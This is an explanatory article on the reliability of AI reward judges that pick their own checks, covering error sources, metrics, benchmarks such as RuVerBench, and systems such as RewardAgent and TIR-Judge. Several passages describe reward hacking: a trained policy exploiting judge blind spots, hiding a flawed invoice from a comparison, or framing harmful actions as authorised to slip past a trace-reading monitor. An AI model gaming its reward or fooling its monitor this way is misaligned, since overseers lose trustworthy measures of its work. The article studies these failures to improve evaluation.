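# Reliability of automated reward judges that choose their own verification checks

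## What a judge that chooses its own checks does, and where it can fail

An automated judge is a language model that decides whether a piece of work meets its requirements. Developers of AI systems use judges to measure how well a system performs and to train it. In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure tries to raise. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts each task several times, and the procedure then makes highly rewarded attempts more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Because the procedure has no other information about the task, it also reinforces attempts that received a high reward they didn't deserve.

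When a task has an exact answer, a short program can compute the reward by comparing numbers or running tests. Much useful work has no answer key. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, call such tasks semi-verifiable, because a program can check some of the requirements while others need judgement. A rubric usually takes the place of the answer key. It lists written requirements, called rubric criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or unmet.

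### What the final answer leaves out

The simplest judge reads the request and the answer and gives a verdict. That may be enough for a summary or a poem, but it works badly for an agent (a model that works through tools such as a browser or a command line), because much of the evidence about an agent's work is outside its answer. Some is in the final state, meaning the files, settings and data as the agent left them, and some is in the trace, the record of the agent's actions and of what its tools returned. Some verdicts also depend on outside facts that the judge does not know. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug dose that has to match current prescribing information. The judge cannot get any of this by reasoning longer about the request and the answer.

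Researchers call a judge that gathers missing evidence an "Agent-as-a-Judge." In their survey, You et al. identify four roles that tools play in such judges. Retrieval brings in facts the model lacks. Log search, table queries and image crops reduce bulky material to excerpts the judge can cite. Code interpreters and solvers test a claim by executing it. Some judges also operate the product, such as by clicking through an application, and base the verdict on what happens. Of the 34 papers on tool-using judges whose interfaces the survey counts, 17 use code execution and 13 use web search.

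The gain from tools depends on whether the task needs them. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same models judge 516 agent trajectories with and without access to the environment. On F1, an accuracy score defined below and given here out of 100, access raised GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Only those two models got tools in the main test. Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1 without them, so a stronger model can still beat a weaker one that has better access. A study by You and colleagues found no uniform advantage for agentic judges on three benchmarks where the judge scores fixed responses. Judging fixed text pairs seldom requires access to a file system, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

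Reading the trace does not replace inspecting the final state, or vice versa. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared a judge that read only the trace with one that inspected only the final state. Of 127 confirmed harms, both judges caught 66, the final-state judge alone caught 33, the trace judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. The paper studies harm rather than task success, but evidence of task success should likewise be split between the trace and the final state.

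### The loop, step by step

You and colleagues write the work of such a judge as a loop. At step $t$ the judge has a picture of the case, $s_t$, which holds everything it has gathered so far, and a rule $\pi$ for choosing the next action $a_t$ (the judge's own rule, not the policy in training). Running the action returns an observation $o_t$, and an update $u$ works that observation into the picture:

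$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

When the loop ends at step $T$, a function $g$ turns the last picture into a verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. The judges discussed here choose each action $a_t$ and the stopping step $T$ themselves, though a judge can also follow a sequence of actions that its designers fixed in advance.

In an invented example, a small firm asks an agent to update its spending report with September's invoices. The folder holds eleven invoices totalling £4,730. The agent overlooks one for £360, writes a September total of £4,370 into the report, and replies that the report is up to date. The rubric criterion requires the September total to cover every invoice in the folder.

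The judge first chooses a check, meaning one test it can run or request. It could open the report, list the folder, add up the invoices or read the trace. If it opens the report, it finds a September row with a plausible total and nothing visibly wrong. Only a comparison with the invoices can expose the gap. The first possible error is therefore in check selection, when the judge runs checks that could not have found the flaw. The judge can also hold the agent to something nobody asked for. The judge prompt in *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on the safety of computer-use agents, includes warnings against this and against failing an episode merely because the judge looked in the wrong place.

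Next, the check has to run properly. Suppose the judge writes a script to add up the invoices, and the script silently skips a scanned page it cannot parse. If that page is the £360 invoice, the two totals agree and the judge accepts bad work, even though it chose a good check. Checks on a live system can also change what they inspect. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) on computer-use agents can query the original device while it is still running. Its protocol keeps evidence from before the inspection separate from a record of the evaluator's own operations.

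After running a check, the judge can misread the result. If the script returns 4,730 and the report contains 4,370, a judge that skims the two numbers may record a match because they have the same digits. Worse, it may cite a result that no check returned.

Weighing findings is a separate step, because they can conflict. If an agent remarks in the trace that it left out one duplicate invoice when no duplicate exists, that remark is the agent's account of its own work, while the sum is evidence because a check returned it. A judge can obtain the right sum, read it correctly, and still accept the agent's explanation over it.

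After each finding, the judge either continues or stops. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the reliability of judges for computer-use agents to two linked decisions, what to check and when to stop. In the spending report, for example, a judge that stops at the plausible September row never checks the invoices. Stopping late costs more money and can leave cases without a verdict. Still, allowing more turns tends to help. When Shi and colleagues raised the turn limit for DeepSeek-V3.2, F1 rose in every category they tested, most steeply when the limit was small. But a judge may stop before it reaches its limit. On 150 computer-use episodes, Setia and colleagues' judge made an average of 12.6 tool calls when it had access to both trace and state, against 24.1 with the state alone, perhaps because the trace supplied a ready answer.

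An error can therefore enter at any of five steps: selecting checks, running them, reading the results, weighing them and deciding when to stop. The verdict should follow from the findings, but someone has to decide what happens when the findings don't settle a question. Sanayei and colleagues' judge marks an undecided criterion as unmet, which will sometimes reject good work. The NorthCUA evaluator can leave a question unresolved, which reflects the uncertainty more accurately but gives a training procedure no reward to use until its developers decide how to score unresolved questions.

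In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) deliberately provoked several of these errors. They gave tool-using judges the trace and the finished environment, then falsely told them, in one sentence, that a domain expert had already found that the work failed (or succeeded). Across four judges and five datasets, this claim overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the same judge had previously got right. A panel of three models compared each reversed run with the original and found that some judges had stopped at the first evidence that agreed with the claim, and some had invented support for it. In most of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals (67% and 75%), the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the claim anyway. These rates were measured with a planted falsehood, so they are weak evidence of how often a judge errs when nobody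 is misleading it. They do establish that a judge can weigh the evidence wrongly even after getting every earlier step right.

### The chance of catching a flaw

For a flaw that one particular check would expose, the steps combine into a simple product:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{right check chosen}) \times P(\text{it reveals the flaw}) \times P(\text{judge heeds it})$$

Each factor assumes that the one before it went well. Stopping too soon lowers the first factor, since the judge never gets to the right check. A faulty script lowers the second, and misreading or deference lowers the third. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 the product is 0.65, so about one flaw in three gets through a judge that does no single step worse than 80% of the time. (Where several checks could expose the same flaw, the judge has more than one chance and the true figure is higher.)

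A fixed list that contains the right check sets the first factor to 1, and the product rises to 0.81. Researchers can measure the last two factors separately from the first by giving a judge its checks. If the list lacks the right check, the first factor is 0 and the judge's skill at reading and weighing makes no difference. Setia and colleagues describe this failure in existing harm tests, where a check that monitors one file path finds nothing when an agent writes the stolen file under another name. In *Grading the Graders*, a conceptual paper, Yin (2026) makes the general point that a passed check confirms what it tested but doesn't show that nothing was missed.

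With the illustrative numbers, a list that covers a share $c$ of the flaws that occur catches $0.81c$ of all flaws, while the judge that chooses its own checks catches 0.65 of them. The list catches more when $c$ exceeds about 0.8. Coverage that high is plausible for a narrow task that people have studied for years, but optimistic for open-ended work, where the policy's behaviour also shifts during training. To combine the two approaches, Setia and colleagues propose running an exploring judge once over a set of tasks and turning any new routes it finds into fixed checks, which take little compute to rerun.

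### Counting a judge's mistakes

To score a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with a trusted reference, usually human labels or a program that tests the outcome. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match. A false positive is a verdict that accepts work which fails the requirement, and a false negative is one that rejects work which meets it. Writing TP for correct acceptances, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

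$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of acceptances that are right, recall is the share of good work that the judge accepts, and F1 is high only if both are high. Suppose 40 of 100 reports are good, and a judge accepts 36 of those along with 12 of the 60 bad ones. Agreement is 84%, precision 75%, recall 90% and F1 0.82. If the same judge gets a harder batch in which only 10 of 100 reports are good, it accepts 9 of them and 18 of the 90 bad ones. Agreement falls only to 81%, but precision drops to 33%, so two of every three rewards go to failed work.

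This also happens in practice. *VeriCUA* (2026), which describes a different system from Wang and colleagues' VeriCUA, reports results for a plain vision-language judge in three online environments. In one of them, the judge agreed with the reference on 71.6% of episodes, but its precision was 42.9%. Coverage also matters when a judge may abstain. On tasks in AndroidWorld, a mobile-phone test environment, the paper's own judge decided only 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those.

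Papers differ on which outcome counts as "positive". Sanayei and colleagues treat an unmet criterion as the positive class, because failures are rarer in their data and matter more. Recall in their results is therefore the share of real failures that the judge reports, so accepting bad work lowers recall rather than precision, as it would in the formulas above. They also built a competing judge, so their comparison is not neutral. On 2,586 human-labelled criteria, a judge that read only the agent's response scored an F1 of at most 0.70 with each of eight underlying models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 0.65. Of the rival judges that could inspect the final state, two scored 0.92, but another, which could also read the trace, scored only 0.52, so access to the evidence does not by itself make a judge accurate.

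### From a wrong verdict to a trained habit

In an evaluation a wrong verdict spoils one data point. In training it changes the policy, and by how much depends on the company it keeps. A common method has the policy make $G$ attempts at the same task, collects rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives attempt $i$ the group-normalised advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\text{std}(r)$ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Wang and colleagues train a computer-use agent this way, with a reward of 1 if their judge declares success and 0 otherwise.

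Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the spending report, and all of them leave out an invoice. If the judge rejects all eight, the rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the policy learns nothing from the task. If the judge wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A single false positive therefore has the largest effect on tasks the policy cannot yet do, where the judge's precision also tends to be worst. False negatives do similar damage on tasks the policy already does well. If all eight attempts are good and the judge rejects one, that attempt gets −2.65.

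Random mistakes of this kind mostly add noise. Mistakes that the policy can repeat are more serious, because training will find them. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, by exploiting errors in the scoring. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the underlying problem as a gap between the true objective $r^*$ and the proxy reward $\tilde{r}$ that training actually uses:

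$$\Delta(x, y) = r^*(x, y) - \tilde{r}(x, y)$$

for a task $x$ and an output $y$. Their definition is the stricter one, in that hacking occurs when optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that score highest on $\tilde{r}$ while $r^*$ gets worse. Neither definition requires intent. It is enough that some flawed attempts score well and that training makes their like more common.

A policy in training can lower any of the three factors in the detection product. If the judge always recomputes the September total but rarely looks at individual entries, errors will remain in the entries. If the judge compares the report with the invoice folder, an attempt that moves the problem invoice out of the folder will pass, because the comparison no longer reveals the problem. A confident claim about a duplicate may lead the judge to disregard a sum it has computed correctly. Measuring how often training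 produces such habits would require experiments that train a policy against a flawed judge.

Setia and colleagues ran a small test of the last of these routes, keeping the agent's command and the resulting state identical while changing the surrounding text. The trace-reading judge caught the harm in 3 of 6 runs when the agent narrated its actions briefly and in 4 of 6 when it narrated them more elaborately. When a preamble framed the action as authorised, detections fell from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6. The judge that saw only the final state caught the harm in all six runs under every condition. With so few runs, neither change in the trace-reading judge's results is distinguishable from chance.

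## How accurate judges are when the checks are given: RuVerBench

A judge can misread the evidence even when it is given the checks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Each of the 2,458 items in their test set, RuVerBench, pairs one piece of work with one rubric criterion, and the judge must decide whether the work meets it.

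The items come from two kinds of task. In deep research (1,615 items), a model answers a question with a long report, which averages about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In agentic coding (843 items), a model works on a software repository with tools, and the judge reads the whole trace, which averages 49,400 tokens. Peng and colleagues took the tasks and the human-written criteria from four existing datasets. They used published outputs where these existed and generated the others with models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Many of the coding criteria concern how the agent worked, such as whether it read a file before editing it or whether it replied in Chinese.

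Peng and colleagues dropped criteria that called for personal taste, that combined several independent conditions, or that depended on information missing from the material. Hired annotators and an internal team then labelled every item without seeing each other's answers. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work.

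RuVerBench measures judges by balanced accuracy, the average of recall (the share of met criteria that the judge accepts) and specificity (the share of unmet criteria that it rejects). Plain agreement with the labels would be misleading, because 83% of the coding criteria are met and a judge that accepted everything would agree with 83% of the coding labels. With balanced accuracy, that judge scores 50 out of 100, as does one that guesses at random.

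### The best and the weakest judges

Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on deep research, with 94.7, and eight others scored above 90. Most models were much further apart on coding, where GPT-5.4 led with 89.4. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, scored 89.3 on research but only 70.8 on coding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, came last on both, with 51.6 on research and 61.7 on coding. Peng and colleagues queried the commercial models in April and May 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

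The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5 on research and 90.5 on coding when scored against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as trained people. These scores slightly overstate the annotators' accuracy, because the final labels were derived from theirs and a mistake that both groups made counts as correct. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be errors in the labels.

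Peng and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. Some judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance. For instance, one criterion required the agent to merge repetitive tests, and GPT-5.4 passed a trace in which the agent had merged only some of them. Other judges added requirements of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right safeguard because the report didn't explicitly call it necessary.

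Strong judges also made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of three of them (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding, which supports using panels of different judges as a reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tended to be permissive on both kinds of task, but GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and permissive on research, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge will be equally strict on different kinds of task.

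### Wording, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues next varied the judging procedure, using six models and a fixed fifth of the benchmark. That subset has about 170 coding criteria. If the share of unmet criteria is the same as in the full benchmark, only about 29 of them are unmet. Changing the verdict on one of those moves the score by nearly two points on average, so small differences in the coding results mean little.

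Prompt wording had a large effect on some judges' scores. Telling the judge to accept a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A more flexible wording, which allowed for equivalent phrasing, lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 8.1 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The evidence is thin, because Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding and had the second-largest change under the strict prompt. It is safer to conclude that developers have to test a prompt on the judge that will use it.

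Batching, or asking the judge about several criteria in one call, lowered scores more. Developers do it to save money, since the judge then processes the long trace only once. On research reports, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding, Kimi K2.6 lost 20.0 points with two criteria per call and 31.3 with four, while GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 with two and 35.4 with five. Kimi K2.6 scores 84.3 on the full coding set, so a loss of 31 points would leave it close to chance. A training run that batches criteria over long traces may be using a far worse judge than the one its developers validated.

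Majority voting asks the same judge several times and takes the most common verdict. If each call is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the majority of an odd number $k$ of calls is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

For $p = 0.7$, this gives 0.78 with three votes, 0.84 with five and 0.90 with nine. For $p = 0.3$, it gives 0.22, 0.16 and 0.10, so voting makes a judge more consistently wrong on any criterion it usually gets wrong. On research, no model gained more than 1.2 points from voting. On coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes and 4.3 with five, but only 4.0 with nine. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. It was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding criteria, and on those its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. Most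 of the benefit comes from the first three to five votes, because voting removes random variation but not the judge's consistent mistakes.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

Developers often report a single pass rate, the share of work that the judge accepts. If they know the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, they can work back to the true share of good work, $\theta$. The judge accepts good work at the rate $q_1$ and bad work at the rate $1-q_0$, so the observed pass rate is

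$$p_{\text{obs}} = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges:

$$\theta = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 70% of the work. The share of good work is then (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The correction is small because the judge wrongly accepts almost as much work as it wrongly rejects. It is larger on a harder batch where only 10% of the work is good. The same judge accepts 27% of that batch, and the formula corrects that to 10%.

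The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers. $J$ equals twice the balanced accuracy (as a fraction) minus 1, so GPT-5.4's coding score on RuVerBench corresponds to a $J$ of roughly 0.79. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's research score corresponds to about 0.03, which would turn a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of about 30 points. The judge's sensitivity and specificity must also be estimated from a sample with human labels. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that accepts 30% of the work, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labelled examples, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

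The formula stays valid when the share of good work changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't. Training a policy can easily change them. If a policy does half its tasks properly and the judge has the same sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8, the observed pass rate is 55%, which the formula corrects to 50%. If training then makes the policy's failures more convincing but no rarer, and the judge's specificity on the new outputs drops to 0.6, the observed rate rises to 65%, which the old correction turns into 64%. The raw scores show a gain of 10 percentage points and the corrected scores a gain of 14, even though the policy still does only half its tasks properly.

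Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, proves the general result. When a judge's error rates change, correcting with the old rates leaves an error of $\delta/J$, where $\delta$ is the part of the change in pass rate that comes only from the change in error rates. This error is larger than $\delta$ for any imperfect judge with a positive $J$. Li also measured how much error rates differ between agents. Three judges assessed fixes from 35 public coding agents for 250 software issues, seeing only the issue and the proposed fix, and Li used automated tests as the reference. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly accepted 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. On the same issues, the judges accepted more failures from more capable agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Correcting each new agent version with its predecessor's error rates raised the average error in the comparison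 from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Part of that increase is sampling noise, which dividing by $J$ also magnifies. Li compared released agents rather than stages of one training run, so the study does not directly show what happens during training. But training rewards a policy for the failures that the judge accepts, so the judge's error rates are unlikely to be steadier during training than they were across the released agents.

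The problem also occurs outside coding. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two small models' answers to biology exam questions, and the judge's $J$ was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one of the paper's comparisons, applying the same correction to both models confidently ranked the less accurate one higher.

Developers can avoid the problem by labelling a fresh sample of the current policy's outputs, as Li recommends. This takes a lot of work, because the judge then contributes little to a comparison of two versions. With 80 labelled tasks, adding its verdicts narrowed Li's intervals by only 5%.

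### Estimating whether one verdict is right

Even a valid correction repairs only the average. In training, each attempt receives its own reward, and a corrected pass rate doesn't identify the attempts that the judge got wrong. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, try to estimate this for each verdict. They define the reliability of a verdict $\hat{y}(x)$ on a case $x$ as the probability that it matches the verified label $Y^*$:

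$$R(x) = P(Y^* = \hat{y}(x) \mid X = x)$$

This differs from the probability that the model itself assigns to its verdict, because a judge can strongly favour a verdict that is wrong.

The estimate uses the judge's hidden activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. Xu and colleagues first run the judge on cases with verified labels and record the activations $h$ at one layer just before the verdict. They group the cases by the verdict $c$ that the judge gave. Within each group, they subtract the average activations of the wrong verdicts from those of the correct ones:

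$$v_c = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c, \text{ correct}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c, \text{ wrong})$$

The score for a new case is the cosine similarity between its activations and the $v_c$ for its verdict, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A logistic curve fitted to other verdicts with known labels converts the score into an estimated probability. The researchers choose the layer using separate validation data. Computing the score doesn't require a second call to the judge.

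Grouping by verdict matters because a judge may usually be right when it rejects work but often wrong when it accepts it. Without the groups, the difference in averages would partly reflect whether the judge rejected or accepted the work, rather than whether its verdict was right.

Xu and colleagues compare three signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a company's private auditing task and on MT-Bench-HJ, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

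| Task | Fine-tuned as a judge? | Stated confidence | Model probability | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | No | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.812 |
| Auditing | Yes | 0.497 | 0.857 | 0.867 |
| MT-Bench-HJ | No | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.710 |
| MT-Bench-HJ | Yes | 0.532 | 0.732 | 0.726 |

This judge's stated confidence is almost unrelated to whether it is right. (The larger Qwen3-14B did better on the auditing task, reaching 0.747 after fine-tuning.) VERA is clearly better than both alternatives before fine-tuning, but afterwards the model's own probability is about as good and much simpler to obtain.

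VERA also depends on labels from the task it is used on. When Xu and colleagues built it on one judging dataset and applied it to five others, it averaged 0.677, slightly below the model's probability, which averaged 0.689. Using labels from each new task raised VERA's average to 0.729, but that figure is optimistic because Xu and colleagues chose the layer on the same data they scored. A change in the policy's outputs could therefore undermine the estimate much as it undermines the pass-rate correction.

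A high AUROC means that the estimates rank verdicts well, but verdicts with an estimated reliability of 90% may not be right 90% of the time. A developer would need to know whether they are before using the estimates to discount rewards. Xu and colleagues use the estimates to choose which examples to emphasise when retraining the judge, and leave their use in reinforcement learning to future work.

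### What supplied criteria and evidence leave untested

In RuVerBench, the judge has no tools and sees a fixed input that is supposed to contain all the evidence it needs. The benchmark therefore measures only how well a judge reads and weighs evidence, which is the last factor in the detection product. It can't show how often the judge would have chosen the right check or stopped too early. It may also underrate some judges, since a judge that could search a 49,000-token trace might find evidence that it misses when reading straight through.

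The labels also limit the benchmark because annotators based them only on the supplied material. If a trace records a command as successful when it actually left a damaged file, the label matches the trace. A judge that opened the file and correctly rejected the work would be marked wrong. To score such a judge fairly, researchers have to preserve the final state and base the labels on it.

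## Judges that choose tools for text answers: RewardAgent and TIR-Judge

Choosing checks is a fairly small problem when the work is a written answer, because the judge has the whole answer and only has to decide whether to count something, run code or look something up. Two systems from 2025 handle this choice differently. RewardAgent prompts an ordinary language model with descriptions of the available checks and asks it to pick. TIR-Judge trains the judge by reinforcement learning, so that it more often uses tools in ways that lead to correct verdicts.

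### RewardAgent: a menu of two checks

Developers often score answers with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and gives each answer a single number. Reward models tend to favour long, detailed answers and to miss factual errors and failures to follow instructions. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built RewardAgent, which combines the score from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, with checks for both kinds of error.

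A language model called the router chooses the checks. Its prompt contains the user's instruction and a short description of each check. The prompt tells the router to pick the constraint check if the instruction sets requirements such as length, keywords, format or order, and the factuality check if an answer might contain claims about the world. The router can pick both or neither.

The router doesn't have access to the answers, so a policy can't change which checks run by writing its answer differently. But this also means the router can't adapt to unexpected content in an answer. If a user asks for a limerick and the answer adds a false historical note, nothing in the request calls for the factuality check. The router also chooses only once, and each check then follows a fixed sequence, so RewardAgent doesn't decide when to stop.

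The factuality check compares two answers. Verifying every claim in a long answer would take many searches, so the check first prompts the model to identify the most significant contradiction between the two. It then writes a search query about that contradiction, gathers evidence and scores both answers for accuracy. The evidence comes from the model's own memory by default, or from Google.

Suppose two answers about a bridge name the same engineer but give different opening dates. The check covers only the dates. If both answers name the wrong engineer, ignoring that error doesn't affect which answer should rank higher. It matters more in training, because rewarding the winner reinforces the wrong name along with the correct date.

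The constraint check starts by listing the explicit constraints that a program could test. For each one, the model writes a Python function that takes the answer and returns true or false. If the function crashes, the model uses the error message to rewrite the code. The check's score is the share of constraints that the answer satisfies. This repair step catches code that fails to run, but not code that runs and tests the wrong thing, such as a function that counts characters when the instruction limits words.

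RewardAgent adds the results to the preference score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the answer, $r_{\text{RM}}$ the reward model's score, $A_x$ the set of checks that the router picked and $a_i$ the result of check $i$. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1 and left weights that adapt to the instruction for future work. With equal weights, the term that differs most between two answers decides which one wins, so a failed check lowers an answer's reward but doesn't rule the answer out. An answer that breaks one of three constraints loses a third of a point, and it still wins if ArmoRM scores it higher by more than that.

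### What the router's mistakes cost

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on picking the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50%. They used the parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench that involve factual correctness. They also built IFBench, whose 444 pairs each contain one answer that meets every constraint and one that breaks at least one. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini averaged 72.5% across the three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone, 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone, and 69.1% for the best competitor, DeepSeek-R1. On IFBench, RewardAgent gained most over ArmoRM where the worse answer broke only one constraint (78.0% against 59.5%). An automated procedure picked the good answers in IFBench, which may favour a judge that also tests constraints automatically.

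When the factuality check used Google instead of the model's memory, the average fell to 70.3%, and the JudgeBench score fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material, but they didn't analyse the cause.

They also compared the router with an ideal choice, which always runs only the factuality check on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and only the constraint check on IFBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two versions of RewardAgent. (The Llama version uses a separate coding model for the constraint check.)

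| Model and choice of checks | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, router | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, ideal | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, router | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ideal | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

The router's mistakes lowered scores by two to four points with GPT-4o mini. With Llama 3 8B, the drop was 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench, where the judge did little better than guessing. With the right check, though, the Llama version beat the GPT-4o mini version on both factual benchmarks. It could carry out the factuality check well enough but couldn't reliably tell when to use it.

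In this comparison, the ideal choice is the same for every item in a benchmark, so a choice tailored to each instruction might score higher. The gap also reflects both leaving out useful checks and adding useless ones, which then count at full weight. Adding useless checks probably accounts for part of the gap. When Peng and colleagues replaced the constraint check with a plain score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 73.1% to 74.7%.

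Peng and colleagues argue that the router saves computation and avoids the errors that unneeded checks would add. They didn't compare it with running both checks every time, the obvious alternative when there are only two. Their results therefore show that a better router would help, but not that using a router is better than not using one.

RewardAgent also did well at best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 32 answers per question for one trivia dataset and two instruction-following datasets. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini picked better answers than ArmoRM, and the ideal choice of checks improved the results further.

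In a further test, the Llama version of RewardAgent selected training data. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scored answer to the lowest-scored one. Before this training, the policy answered 54.8% of trivia questions correctly. Training on answers chosen by the reward model ArmoRM alone lowered that to 51.6%, while training on RewardAgent's choices raised it to 55.3%. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the policy scored 58.2% with RewardAgent's data and 52.7% with ArmoRM's. So even a judge that chooses its checks badly can select better training data than a reward model alone. But the researchers scored all the answers before training began, so the policy could not adapt to the judge's errors as it could in reinforcement learning.

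### TIR-Judge: learning from right and wrong verdicts

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to write and run Python while judging. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The judge reasons in text, can write and run a program and read its output, and repeats these steps until it gives a verdict.

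In one example, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. The trained judge wrote a few lines of code to count the Os and check for capitals. The two answers had 58 and 60 Os, but only the first was all in capitals, so the judge chose it. Untrained Qwen3-8B, working without code, counted 23 and 20 Os and chose the second answer on the grounds that it had more.

During training, the judge attempts each case eight times and learns from the group-normalised advantages. The procedure skips cases where every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. Each attempt earns the reward

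$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $R_c$ is 1 if the judge prefers the answer that the label marks as better. $R_t$ is 1 if all the judge's code runs without errors and it makes at most three tool calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0, a right verdict that breaks one of the other rules earns 0.1, and a right verdict that breaks none earns 1.

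Suppose three of the eight attempts earn 1, one reaches the right verdict although its code crashed, and four reach the wrong verdict. The advantages are +1.29 for each of the first three, −0.60 for the attempt that crashed and −0.81 for each wrong verdict. Training therefore discourages a crash almost as strongly as a wrong verdict. A right verdict earns 1 whether the test behind it was decisive or irrelevant, so training doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

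On safety and general helpfulness tasks, $R_f$ is 1 only if the judge also uses no tools. Xu and colleagues thus decided in advance that the judge shouldn't use Python on about 5,000 of their 26,361 training examples. They also wrote separate prompts for judging with and without Python, and the prompts that offer it include suggested uses such as counting words, checking calculations and running test cases. The judge therefore learns less about when to use a tool than it might seem, and mostly has to learn which program to write and how to interpret the output. Because it can make at most three calls, it also has little to learn about when to stop, which VeriCUA trains directly.

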